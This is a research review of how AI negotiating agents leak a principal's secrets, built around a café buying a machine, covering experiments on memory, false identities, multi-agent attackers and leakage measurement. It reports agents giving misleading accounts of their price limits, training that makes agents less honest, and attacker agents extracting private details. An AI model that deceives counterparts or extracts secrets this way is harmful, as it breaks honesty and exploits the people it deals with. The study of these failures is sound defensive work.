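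Against such a dealer, a delegate that states its budget loses far more than one that lets the dealer narrow it to a range. Withholding the exact figure is only partial protection, because a firm could use a separate program to calculate the most likely limit and give it to the model as a plain number. The experiment did not test giving the model an estimate instead of the true facts, but an estimate off by $100 would probably bring the firm most of the benefit.

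The models did well without reading the counterpart closely. Claude Opus 4.6 took about 70% of the surplus in the deals it closed, averaged over buying and selling. A dealer's agent that did the same would charge the café about $7,680, or $480 more than the even split. Every model took a smaller share when the counterpart's wording truthfully reflected its stance than when it revealed little, because friendly messages led the models to concede too much. This drop in share was smaller when Zhang and colleagues used price histories of real products.

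Some AI sellers collect almost no evidence of a buyer's budget. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), three models sold packages of car options to 7,500 simulated buyers with hidden budgets. Each seller had up to five rounds, but in nearly every sale the buyer accepted the price in the first round.

| Seller | Deals reached | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple concession rule | 73% | $14,774 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | $6,749 |
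| Random moves | 58% | $6,572 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | almost 100% | $5,980 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 |

The concession rule started at about 2.2 times list price and came down toward 1.1 times. It won partly because many simulated buyers would pay far more than list price, which a model trained on real car prices had little basis to predict. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Lei tried a reasoning model in 100 negotiations, and it also settled in the first round.

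These sellers did not exploit most buyers' budgets, but training can change that. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one AI seller bargained privately with three AI buyers, who had low, middling and high budgets. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer. All the buyers opened with bids between 25% and 30% of the list price, whatever their budgets, so the seller had to identify the buyer with the highest budget from their later behaviour.

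General-purpose models sold to the richest buyer in 35% to 57% of their deals, compared with 33% for choosing at random. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort contacted nearly all the buyers but sold to the richest in only 38.2% of its deals. A much smaller model, trained with the profit on each sale as its reward, sold to the richest buyer in 99.5% of its deals. In those deals it captured 70% of the difference between its cost and the list price, compared with 18% for GPT-5.1.

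In one sale, for example, the trained seller offered a stroller accessory that had cost it $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. It quoted the list price to each buyer in turn and watched which buyers raised their bids. One went from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, while the others stayed low, and the seller took the $32.50. Before training, the same model had talked to only one buyer and sold for $19.00. The seller learned to provoke informative bids because doing so was profitable, though nobody had taught it to estimate budgets.

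*Learning to Sell* (2026), a later study in which one seller offers several products, reports a similar result. It found that training a model on the seller's profit made the model better at distinguishing buyers by what they would pay. The trained model matched or beat general-purpose models with more than a trillion parameters. Both studies used simulated buyers, so neither shows how such a seller would do against people or commercial delegates.

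The first trained seller was less accurate in an unfamiliar market. Liu and colleagues gave it five buyers instead of three, changed the range of budgets and let the buyers choose their own opening bids. It closed 70.7% of its deals with the richest buyer. GPT-5.1 without reasoning reached 69.1%, although it talked to barely more than one buyer on average. It could do this because the highest opening bid came from the richest buyer 63.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. These buyers had been trained to bargain hard, but their first bids still reflected their budgets. A delegate can remove that clue by opening at the same fraction of the list price whatever its limit. Every buyer in the three-buyer market did that, and the trained seller still found the richest one from later bids.

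## Combining disclosures across sessions, identities and memory

The trained seller needed several bids to find the richest buyer, and the dealer in the café example needed several answers to find the café's limit. A principal might therefore limit how much its delegate tells any one counterpart. Suppose the café's owner allows two yes/no answers about price in each conversation, and the delegate must then make an offer or leave. In the six-question search, the first two answers placed the café's limit between $7,500 and $8,750, so the dealer could safely quote no more than $7,500.

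The dealer can get around this rule by returning to a delegate that has no memory of the earlier conversation, approaching the delegate under several names, or pooling its records with other sellers, perhaps through a shared platform.

### Three enquirers with two answers each

Suppose the delegate posts a request for the machine on a marketplace, and a showroom, an online outlet and a repair shop reply. All three are the same dealer. The dealer keeps the three conversations open at once and uses the answers from all of them to choose each new question. The showroom asks about $7,500, the outlet about $8,750 and the repair shop about $8,100, and then each asks one more question.

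| Enquirer | Answers | Limit according to these answers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showroom | $7,500 yes, $8,450 no | $7,500 to $8,450 | $950 |
| Online outlet | $8,750 no, $8,300 yes | $8,300 to $8,750 | $450 |
| Repair shop | $8,100 yes, $8,375 yes | $8,375 to $10,000 | $1,625 |
| All three together | Six answers | $8,375 to $8,450 | $75 |

The delegate follows its rule in every conversation, yet the dealer can now safely quote $8,375, which is $875 more than two answers would have allowed. The two answers the repair shop received would justify that quote by themselves, but the shop knew to ask about $8,375 only because the dealer had already heard the other answers.

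Three unconnected sellers would learn much less by comparing answers afterwards. If each had asked about $7,500 and $8,750, they would have the same two answers three times. Even if they had asked about six different, evenly spaced prices, the answers would only place the limit in one of seven intervals, each about $714 wide. Six questions, each chosen after seeing the previous answer, can distinguish 64 intervals.

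### A dealer with records and a delegate without them

The dealer could get the same six answers under one name by coming back on three different days, as long as the delegate doesn't remember the earlier visits. An agent built on a language model has access to an earlier conversation only if its software saved it and makes it available again. A delegate without such a memory starts each conversation with the budget and the opening date in its instructions, but no record of what it has already revealed to help it protect them.

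The dealer can keep every answer, but the delegate has no record of earlier conversations. It cannot count its answers over the week, notice that Wednesday's first question continues from Monday's last one, or make sure that it answers the same question the same way. If it deliberately gives some wrong answers at random, it makes a fresh random choice each time, so the dealer can ask repeatedly and go by the majority. A record would let the delegate repeat its first answer, and the dealer would learn nothing by asking again. Accidental slips also add up. A delegate with a 5% chance of revealing its budget in any one conversation has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten, if the conversations are independent.

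Because of the ratchet effect, a buyer that expects to meet the same seller again has a reason to reveal less, but a delegate that doesn't recognise the seller can't act on it. The café's 12-day deadline leaves little time for return visits, but the danger is greater for regular purchases such as coffee beans.

No published experiment appears to have measured what a counterpart learns about one delegate's secret over repeated negotiations, or by using several buyer or seller identities. The closest is the audit by Das and colleagues, in which a single-turn attacker kept no information between attempts and achieved little. A counterpart that kept a record of earlier answers would probably do better, since it could build on them.

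*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining in supply chains, reports what happened within each negotiation. When buyers made the first offer, those of the two private types asked for 77.8 and 41.6 units on average. A supplier that kept a record of these offers could begin a later negotiation with the same buyer with a good idea of the buyer's type, provided the type hadn't changed.

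### Why a name proves so little

A delegate with memory could count how many answers it has given each counterpart. But the count is useful only if different names belong to different parties, and a delegate that meets strangers online has little way to check whether they do.

Computer scientists met this problem in peer-to-peer systems, which are networks of computers with no central operator. Some of these systems divide a task among several machines so that no single owner sees all the data, but this fails if one owner secretly runs them all under forged identities. Douceur named this a *Sybil attack* in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

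His reasoning starts from what a stranger can prove by exchanging messages. Two strangers can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as each solving a hard computing puzzle within a time limit. A party with three times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as three. If the tests happen at different times, even a weak party can pass as any number, because it can reuse the same computer for each puzzle. Asking accepted participants to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either, since a large enough group of false identities can vouch for more.

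Douceur's argument about timing fits the three enquirers well, though it was not about bargaining. Sellers contact the café when they like, so the delegate can't test them all at once. A dealer that wants to complete a sale will eventually need a bank account and a delivery van, which are harder to fake than a name, but the false enquirers can leave before anyone asks for these.

A trusted authority could certify each seller. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the only approach that could eliminate the attack. The authority would have to make sure nobody got two certificates. In practice, this takes a manual or in-person check, which may be expensive.

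Bidders in auctions can profit from false names even when nobody is trying to learn a secret. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied internet auctions that sell several goods at once, where a new email address costs almost nothing. They began with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. If every bidder has only one name, bidding honestly is always the best strategy in this auction.

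In their example, one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and both at 14. A rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. If the first bidder uses one name, it wins both goods and pays 12, the value the rival loses. If it uses two names and bids 7 for one good under each, it still wins both, but each name pays only 5. This is because the others would get goods worth 12 to them without that name's bid, and they get goods worth 7 with it. The bidder therefore pays 10 in total instead of 12.

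Yokoo and colleagues proved that when bidders can use false names, no auction for combinations of goods, whatever its rules, can always give the goods to those who value them most and also make a single honest bid every bidder's best strategy. They also found conditions under which bidders gain nothing from false names in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, and a sale of one machine meets those conditions. The dealer's false names are still useful when the café wants only one machine, because the dealer uses them to collect answers rather than goods.

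*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, lists false identities as a threat. It discusses them as a way to manipulate reputation scores or stage sham trades, not as a way to learn a buyer's budget.

### Records from genuinely separate sellers

Checking identities does not prevent real, separate firms from sharing what they know. Yokoo and colleagues describe false-name bidding as a very restricted form of collusion, so a defence against false names may not prevent other kinds of cooperation.

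Competing dealers have a reason not to share the café's budget with each other, because a rival that learns the café can pay $8,400 might sell it a machine first. A platform that earns a percentage of each sale has less reason to keep the figure private, because it earns more from a higher price whichever dealer wins. Meta already supplies agents to both consumers and businesses. A company in that position could hold the records it would need to use one side's conversations to help the other, though this does not show that Meta does so.

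Whoever pools the records must also recognise that they concern the same buyer. A platform can tell from the account. Separate dealers would have to match the details, which wouldn't be hard if each had heard from a café in the same town that wanted the same refurbished model within 12 days.

### When the delegate has a memory

A memory would let the delegate recognize a returning dealer and keep count of its answers. It could also give the delegate more to reveal, because using a memory changes what people say next.

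Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied this with 300 users simulated by Claude Sonnet 5. Each user had 24 personal attributes, such as income, occupation and health insurance, taken from a real respondent to a US census survey. Each talked with a support agent in 80 sessions of up to ten turns. The support agent was GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek V4-Flash.

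The support model wrote a summary after every session, whether or not the agent had a memory. The only difference was that an agent with a memory could read the earlier summaries during later conversations. The support model then tried to infer the user's attributes from all the summaries. Since both conditions produced the same kind of record, any difference in what it inferred came from how the conversations had gone.

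Users disclosed the exact value of an attribute about equally often in the first session, when the memory was empty, and in the opening messages of later sessions. But after the agent had replied, 18.5% of user messages disclosed an exact value if the agent had a memory, compared with 12.1% if it did not.

More than a third of the replies from agents with a memory used a value from an earlier session, often taking it for granted. In one case, a user mentioned changing shifts, and in a later session the agent treated shift work as known. The user agreed and added a new detail, which went into the next summary. Users often didn't correct such assumptions, and some of the uncorrected assumptions also ended up in the summaries, despite instructions to record only what the user had said.

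Memory mainly turned hints into exact values. For attributes that a user had already hinted at, first exact disclosures happened 1.5 times per 100 user messages with memory and 0.7 times without. For attributes with no earlier hint, the rates were almost the same, at 0.6 and 0.5.

To test whether the process reinforces itself, Kaneko and colleagues continued the conversations for ten more sessions and removed every mention of one random group of attributes from the agent's replies. First exact disclosures fell from 58 to 37 per 1,000 attributes, more than twice the reduction they would expect if each mention affected only the user's next message.

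Declining to discuss an attribute did not reliably protect it. In a version where users were told not to state or confirm their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than those who had it. After a refusal, the model's next guess moved toward "not covered", which made its guesses more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones. Refusals about citizenship, disability, employment and income also moved the guesses toward the more sensitive values.

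These were conversations between users and their own assistants, with no opponent and no price to negotiate, so any lesson for bargaining is an inference. A dealer's agent with a memory might remark, "Since you open on the 20th, we should book delivery now," and the café's delegate might confirm the date or say nothing about it. The remark would work like feigned prior knowledge, even if nobody had designed the agent to extract secrets. The finding about refusals also suggests that a language model may draw inferences from silence, which is one of the conditions for unravelling. The café would want to hide a high budget, so a refusal to disclose its budget could raise the dealer's estimate.

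The users' behaviour is also simulated, apart from a pilot with eight people. For every participant in that pilot, the model inferred more attributes for the first time during periods with memory than during periods without it. A short instruction to the agent not to state users' attributes, presuppose them or ask users to confirm them reduced leakage to about the level without memory, and kept most of the improvement in the quality of its replies. The instruction might also work for a delegate, but a counterpart's agent does not have to follow it.

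### Harmless notes that reveal something together

A delegate with a memory can also combine scattered facts itself and state the result. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 artificial cases to test this in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one, a user gives the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third session lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. The delegate must combine all three sessions to infer that the user will attend counselling there on that date.

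The agent then received an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive fact. With six memory systems, it stated the whole fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when it could read all the original conversations. The lower rates were partly due to poor memory, since the system with the lowest rate supplied all the necessary details in only about 60% of trials.

The links between the notes mattered as much as the details in them. Yang and colleagues took names and reference numbers that appeared in several notes and replaced them with unrelated labels. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, the disclosure rate fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with the memory system MemGPT, and from 25.6% to 8.7% with the full history. These figures come from one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, working on its own user's data, but they suggest that dealers who pool their records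 would learn much less if they couldn't tell which records concerned the same café.

### One memory and many recipients

A personal agent usually uses one memory to write to many people, such as a landlord, a doctor and an employer. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such an agent reveals in total. It used ten fictional people with an average of 147 attributes and about 46 tasks each. For each task, some attributes were necessary to share and others were inappropriate. The model received the person's whole memory and wrote one message to the recipient.

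A violation was counted when the model revealed an attribute at least once in a task where it should have withheld it. For GPT-5, violations rose from 0.1% of such attributes after one task to 9.6% after 40. When the model wrote five versions of each message, the total reached 25.1%, because different versions revealed different facts. This is the closest published figure to what a dealer might gain by repeating a request to a delegate that doesn't remember earlier ones.

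These totals can only rise, because an attribute counts from its first leak onwards. No single recipient sees all the leaked attributes. The totals describe what someone would know after collecting every message, as a platform that carried the messages could. In a lease negotiation task, a model told the landlord that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended. A landlord could use that fact to judge how desperate the tenant was, even though it isn't a price.

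Across the eight models in the main comparison, violation rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, with five versions of each message. But GPT-4o also shared only 44% of the facts that recipients needed. Models often identified the right subject but not which details to share. In messages to a financial aid office, for example, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. A delegate that must discuss prices but not the budget faces the same difficulty.

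The test counts a leak only if a message explicitly states the entire value, so "a bit over eight thousand" would not count. GPT-5 also produced the labels for what was appropriate, which may have raised its score. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that the published data lacks many of those labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

Training can reduce the accumulation. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a violation rate of about 26% after 48 tasks for a small untrained model, and below 5% with a method that trains a model to judge what each situation calls for.

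### Reaching a secret through other agents

A counterpart may be able to get a principal's secrets from another agent that has talked to the delegate, without talking to the delegate itself. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Topology Matters*, using networks of four to six agents working on a shared task for up to ten rounds. One agent had a document containing personal details, and another, the attacker, tried to get them by claiming that the task required them. The rest cooperated normally. In each round, agents saw messages only from those they were connected to, so a detail sometimes had to pass through several agents to reach the attacker.

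More connections between agents generally meant more leakage. With four agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker recovered 29.7% of the details when every agent was connected to every other, and 17.5% when the agents formed a branching tree. The distance between attacker and target made a larger difference. In a chain of six agents, an attacker next to the target recovered 21.8%, while one at the opposite end recovered 1.3%. Most of the leakage happened in the first few rounds.

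Leakage also depended on the model. GPT-4o leaked only about 1% to 5% of the details in any layout, and the ranking of layouts was less consistent for the models that leaked little. All four models in the study are now old. The agents were also cooperating, and none had a commercial reason to withhold information, so the rates may not apply to bargaining.

The café's delegate might tell a delivery company's agent when the machine has to arrive, and the dealer might then ask that agent about its schedule. In the experiments with Llama, dates, times and places leaked most often, and official identity numbers almost never did. Other agents would need a fact like the opening date for ordinary work and might pass it on without recognising it as a secret.

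## Whether AI agents foresee what others can infer

To recognise that the café's opening date is risky to share, an agent would have to predict what the dealer could infer from it. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know, believe and want *theory of mind*.

A model may disclose something carelessly because it can't work out what others could infer from it, or because it can but doesn't unless something prompts it to. The difference matters to the café's owner because a reminder in the delegate's instructions can fix only the second problem.

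### What one careful reply requires

Suppose the dealer says standard delivery takes three weeks, and the delegate is about to reply that this would be too late. To see the danger in that reply, the delegate has to do several things before sending it.

| What the delegate has to do | For the reply "three weeks would be too late" |
|---|---|
| Know what the dealer already knows | An importer charges $7,800 but takes three weeks. A local shop delivers in days and charges about $9,000. |
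| Predict how the reply will change the dealer's beliefs | The dealer will conclude that the café is in a hurry and can't use the importer. |
| See which secrets this affects | The reply reveals the deadline and the weak outside option. In the earlier example of 100 buyers, it also raises the chance of a limit of $8,000 or more from 40% to 70%. |
| Act on the prediction | The delegate can ask for every delivery option and its price, as a buyer with plenty of time might, and choose one after settling the price of the machine. |

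The delegate only needs to know that buyers in a hurry tend to pay more, not the exact probabilities. But a mistake in any row of the table can spoil the result. A delegate that got each row right 80% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 41% of the time.

Most experiments give the model some of the information it would otherwise have to work out, such as which facts are sensitive. Their results therefore depend heavily on what the model still has to work out.

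### Secrets divided among several agents

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether agents notice that someone is combining their answers. In its 119 scenarios, several agents each hold a table of records, and no single table contains the secret. In one, the questioner starts with the employee numbers of passengers to Honolulu and wants to know who flew at the company's expense. One agent can match these numbers to payment methods, another to names and departments, and another to approvals. Together, the answers identify a woman in marketing who used a company voucher.

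Patil and colleagues also gave the questioner harmless goals that required combining answers in the same way, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything. The questioner always ran on Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, while the agents holding the records ran on one of three models. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed to get the secret, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which it reached its goal.

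| What the agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also had a list of risky combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also had the history of questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Modelled the questioner's intent | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Took several votes from one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
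| Shared histories and voted together | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With ordinary reasoning, the questioner failed equally often in sensitive and harmless scenarios: 31.1% of each against Qwen and 34.1% of each against Gemini. These two models showed no sign of telling a dangerous series of questions from a safe one, and some of the failures may have been the questioner's own mistakes. GPT-5 did much better without any special prompt. The questioner failed against it about twice as often when the goal was sensitive as when it was harmless.

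Adding the history of questions raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 75.9% to 92.1%. Gemini's rate rose by about five points and Qwen's fell by six, but changes that small could easily be chance. An agent given the record of a conversation therefore may not use it, which matters for any safeguard that relies on running records.

Prompting the agents to model the questioner's intent made a large difference for Qwen and Gemini, but the prompt already contained much of the reasoning. It included the earlier questions and the combination of facts that would be dangerous, and the agents had to judge whether the questioner seemed to be collecting all or most of that combination. In the café example, the delegate would be told that the delivery date, the rival's quote and the reaction to $8,500 together reveal the budget, and would only have to match the questions to that pattern.

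The ordinary prompt may also have made the models look worse than they are. The version Patil and colleagues print for agents with a history lists two actions, answering or asking another agent, and does not mention refusing.

The voting defences worked partly because a single vote to block was enough. If an agent would block a dangerous question 60% of the time, the chance of at least one block in three independent votes is 94%. The same rule would raise the chance of wrongly blocking a harmless question from 15% to 39%. Agents completed more of the harmless tasks when they shared histories than when they modelled intent. Sharing histories also gave the best balance for Gemini, but its agents still blocked the secret and completed the harmless task in only 61.8% of matched pairs.

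Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for every scenario, so they treat its success as an approximate upper bound. A real dealer would have to work out for itself that delivery dates help reveal budgets. But the bound covers only planning, since a more capable questioner might word the same requests more persuasively. The agents also weren't bargaining, whereas in the café's case, blocking a harmless question could leave the owner without the machine.

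### Recognising a secret and sending it anyway

A delegate can also recognize that a fact is private and still reveal it. In *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was correct 98.0% of the time when asked whether particular pieces of information were sensitive. When it had to complete tasks such as writing an email, it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases, even when instructed to be discreet. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy, and a typical line was "All information is relevant, I'm gonna draft an email now."

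Researchers had already seen this gap in older models. Wang and colleagues trace the finding to work that includes ConfAIde, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether models correctly judge what they should share.

PrivacyChecker reduces leaks by making the model list each piece of information it might send. For each item, the model writes down who would receive it, whom it concerns and whether sharing it is appropriate. This cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3%, while its helpfulness fell from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 3. Writing the judgements down mattered most for a weaker model, Qwen3-14B, which leaked in 15.9% of cases when it stated them and 30.6% when it made them without stating them.

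Wang and colleagues then read all 36 cases in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, still leaked information despite the checker. In 18, the model had wrongly judged that sharing was acceptable. In 11, it had correctly decided to withhold the information and then included it anyway. Most of the rest were missed items or errors by the model that scored the test. Both explanations for careless disclosure therefore apply to the same model.

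Leaks were also more common in realistic working conditions. In PrivacyLens-Live, a version of the test with working email and note-taking tools, OpenAI's o3 leaked in 26.3% of cases, compared with 17.4% when given a prepared record of the same work. Failed searches and irrelevant results cluttered the live runs. In one case, the agent retrieved a confidential strategy but missed the public presentation it could have shared instead.

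Juneja and colleagues compared negotiating agents that had an explicit list of private items with agents that had to work out from context what was private. The list reduced leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If agents had leaked mostly because they didn't know what was private, the list should have prevented many more leaks.

These studies mostly concern facts that an agent could state outright, not hints such as "slightly over."

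### Guessing what the other side believes

An agent needs some idea of what the other side now believes to judge how much it has revealed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind or Message?* after 160 negotiations over five issues, such as the terms of a job or a supply contract. Each side had a private table showing how much it valued every outcome. A model then read each transcript from one side's position and reported its beliefs about the other side.

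The agent identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimate of the least the other side would accept was off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. But it correctly predicted what the other side believed the agent's top priority was 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was often mistaken.

The model may err on the side of caution by overestimating how much it has revealed. In 68.8% of cases, it answered that the other side had identified its true priority, but that answer was correct only about half the time. Human sources questioned with the Scharff technique tend instead to underestimate how much they have revealed.

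This is encouraging for a delegate, but with a large reservation, because one model answered every question for both sides. It was therefore predicting what a copy of itself would conclude from the same transcript. A human dealer, or one that uses another model, may be harder to predict. Li and colleagues also asked their questions after the bargaining had ended, whereas a delegate has to predict a sentence's effect before sending it.

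The model also tended to attribute its own priorities to others. Li and colleagues gave it the same transcripts with different private tables. It identified a party's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched that party's, but only 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. Its stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong, so a delegate couldn't use it to decide when to be more careful.

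*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a game without conversation to separate inferring a belief from using one. Models played repeated hide-and-seek, with two hiding places, against programs that formed beliefs about the model's next move by known rules, so the researchers could check exactly what each opponent believed.

When GPT-5.4 was given the opponent's actual beliefs, the share of its choices that matched the best move rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. When it was given the opponent's rules instead, it calculated the opponent's probabilities almost exactly in 52 of 54 rounds. But when it had only the history of moves, asking it to state the opponent's beliefs did not reliably improve its predictions, and the beliefs it stated had more than twice the squared error of always guessing 50%. These tests are small, and an opponent's moves in such a game may reveal less than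 a dealer's remarks do. Still, they suggest that even a strong model can use an opponent's beliefs much more easily than it can infer them.

Models can make some inferences as listeners. In a conversation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller's agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 said that an offer of 25 was below its cost. In its private reasoning, the buyer's agent, running on GPT-5.1, combined this remark with the seller's asking prices of 45 and 34. The seller's agent later rejected 26 for the same reason, which gave the buyer's agent more evidence about the cost. One conversation proves little, but in this one the seller's agent volunteered the kind of evidence that the buyer's agent was using.

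### Acting on the prediction

A correct belief protects the principal only if the agent uses it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents bargained over ten terms of a car sale, and some were given a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The informed agents described these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but often used them just to please the other side. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it. Requiring the agents to name something to demand in return for each concession didn't make their final deals more efficient.

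Agents sometimes hide what their offers would reveal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, high-type buyers could gain by imitating low-type buyers, and did so 13.8% of the time. Low-type buyers imitated the high type only 1.3% of the time. But high-type buyers imitated the low type less often when buyers were impatient, although bargaining theory predicts that they should do it more often.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) examined whether models tell the truth about their price limits. Pairs of agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap, exchanging messages and prices for up to six rounds. In some negotiations, one agent was given both limits, while the other was given only its own and a range for its opponent's. GPT-5.2 rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 meant withholding information without lying and 1 meant making misleading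 but technically true claims.

The informed agents of all five models scored between 1.01 and 1.26 on average. They tried to give a false impression of their limits rather than just keeping quiet about them, which suggests that they understood how a direct statement could hurt them. In another negotiation, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. A café owner who asked only for the budget to stay private may not want the delegate to invent a lower one.

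Miceli-Barone and colleagues also rated the agents' credulity, with 2 again as the neutral point. Agents that faced a better-informed opponent scored between 2.25 and 2.69, so they were slightly too trusting. When neither agent knew the other's limit, as in the café's case, the agents of four models were mildly sceptical, scoring between 1.44 and 1.89.

The less-informed side usually got the better deal. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, the buyer took 58% to 70% of the surplus. When only the buyer knew them, the seller took 62% to 68%. The informed agents tended to give way to the other side's ambitious opening price. Secrecy still matters to the café, because an AI dealer may profit from what it learns, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

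Training can make agents bargain harder but less honestly. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to increase the buyer's profit, the price moved in the buyer's favour by about 45% of the surplus and the model's honesty score fell by 0.35. Training the seller instead lowered honesty by up to 0.72.

Foresight may also need training. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, had a small model write down what the other side wanted, choose its move and predict the response. This routine improved results only after the model was trained on examples of it. Better outcomes correlated with skill at predicting the other side's next action, but not with skill at inferring its preferences. The researchers measured results by the value of the deal, so the routine's effect on secrecy is unknown.

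### Missing ability or missing prompt

When an agent reveals something, the transcript alone rarely shows why. *EnactToM* (2026) describes a household task in which two agents each had a private goal that conflicted with the shared one. Both announced their private goals in their first messages. The paper treats this as a failure to reason about how a message changes what others believe and do. But developers train models to be open and cooperative, so the agents might have foreseen the effect and told their teammates anyway.

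The second explanation fits better for secrets that an agent could state outright. GPT-4o identified nearly all of them when asked, and a prompt that made it check each item prevented most of its leaks. The misleading claims about price limits also suggest that models can predict how a direct statement would harm their position.

The evidence is weaker for secrets that a counterpart has to piece together. GPT-5 seems to need little prompting once it can see the earlier questions. Qwen and Gemini blocked most dangerous requests only when the prompt asked about intent or when a single vote was enough to block an answer, and in all of these cases they had been told which combination was dangerous. Without these measures, they may not have looked for a pattern, or they may have been unable to find one. Testing the intent prompt without the list of dangerous combinations would help to separate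 these explanations, but Patil and colleagues did not include this among the six defences they compared.

Until someone runs that test, the café's owner should assume that "keep the budget private" is not enough. The owner should also explain in the instruction that delivery dates, rival quotes and reactions to prices help a dealer estimate the budget. The delegate then wouldn't have to discover for itself that delivery is connected to money. It might become too cautious and refuse to discuss delivery at all, so the owner should also tell it how to arrange a date.

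## Measuring leakage when the secret is never stated

The simplest way for a café owner to test those warnings is to add them to the delegate's instructions and search its messages for "8,400". That search would find nothing in the conversation about paperwork and delivery, even though the dealer inferred that the limit was between $8,000 and $8,500.

Researchers have three other ways to look for a leak. They can ask a language model to judge whether the conversation hints at the secret. They can run an *inference adversary*, which is a person, model or statistical procedure that guesses the secret from what the delegate said or did. Or they can measure how much money the principal loses. Each of these methods usually catches leaks that the simpler ones miss, but the amount lost also depends on the dealer. If the dealer ignores the evidence, as many AI sellers did in earlier experiments,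 the café loses nothing, but it might still lose money to the next dealer.

### A judge that reads for hints

The version of MAGPIE described earlier counted only exact private values. The October 2025 version by Juneja and colleagues, which has 200 tasks for three to seven agents, also counts hints. After each negotiation, GPT-5 reads the whole transcript and answers a yes/no question about each private fact, such as whether it can infer that a chairman has a personal financial interest in a project. It then grades the leakage as none, partial or full. A verbatim disclosure is a full leak. If the chairman only remarks that the project would help his finances and career, the leak is partial.

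The table gives the share of private facts that agents leaked when their instructions listed what to keep private.

| Model | Full leaks | Partial leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10.1% | 21.5% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 40.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 48.0% | 56.0% |

More than two thirds of every model's leaks were partial. Someone who counted only full leaks would rank GPT-4 second best of the five, but it is the worst once hints count. Without the list of private facts, the totals ranged from 35.1% for GPT-5 to 61.4% for GPT-4. (The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate with explicit instructions, but the detailed results put that rate at 25.0%.)

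Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes. It also has an advantage over a real counterpart, because the question it answers contains the secret. A judge told about the chairman's financial interest may flag a remark as a hint even if it would mean nothing to a stranger. The grades are also coarse, since a remark that rules out a tenth of the possible budgets and one that narrows the budget to within $100 could both count as partial.

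### Four measures of one reply

An inference adversary allows a finer measurement. Suppose the dealer estimates the café's spending limit from past sales to similar cafés. It assigns a 40% chance to $6,900, 30% to $7,400, 20% to $7,900 and 10% to $8,400, the true figure. It then mentions a price of $8,500. Cafés with either of the two higher limits would call this "slightly over", and the rest would call it "far too much". The dealer, whose cost is $6,000, then makes one final offer.

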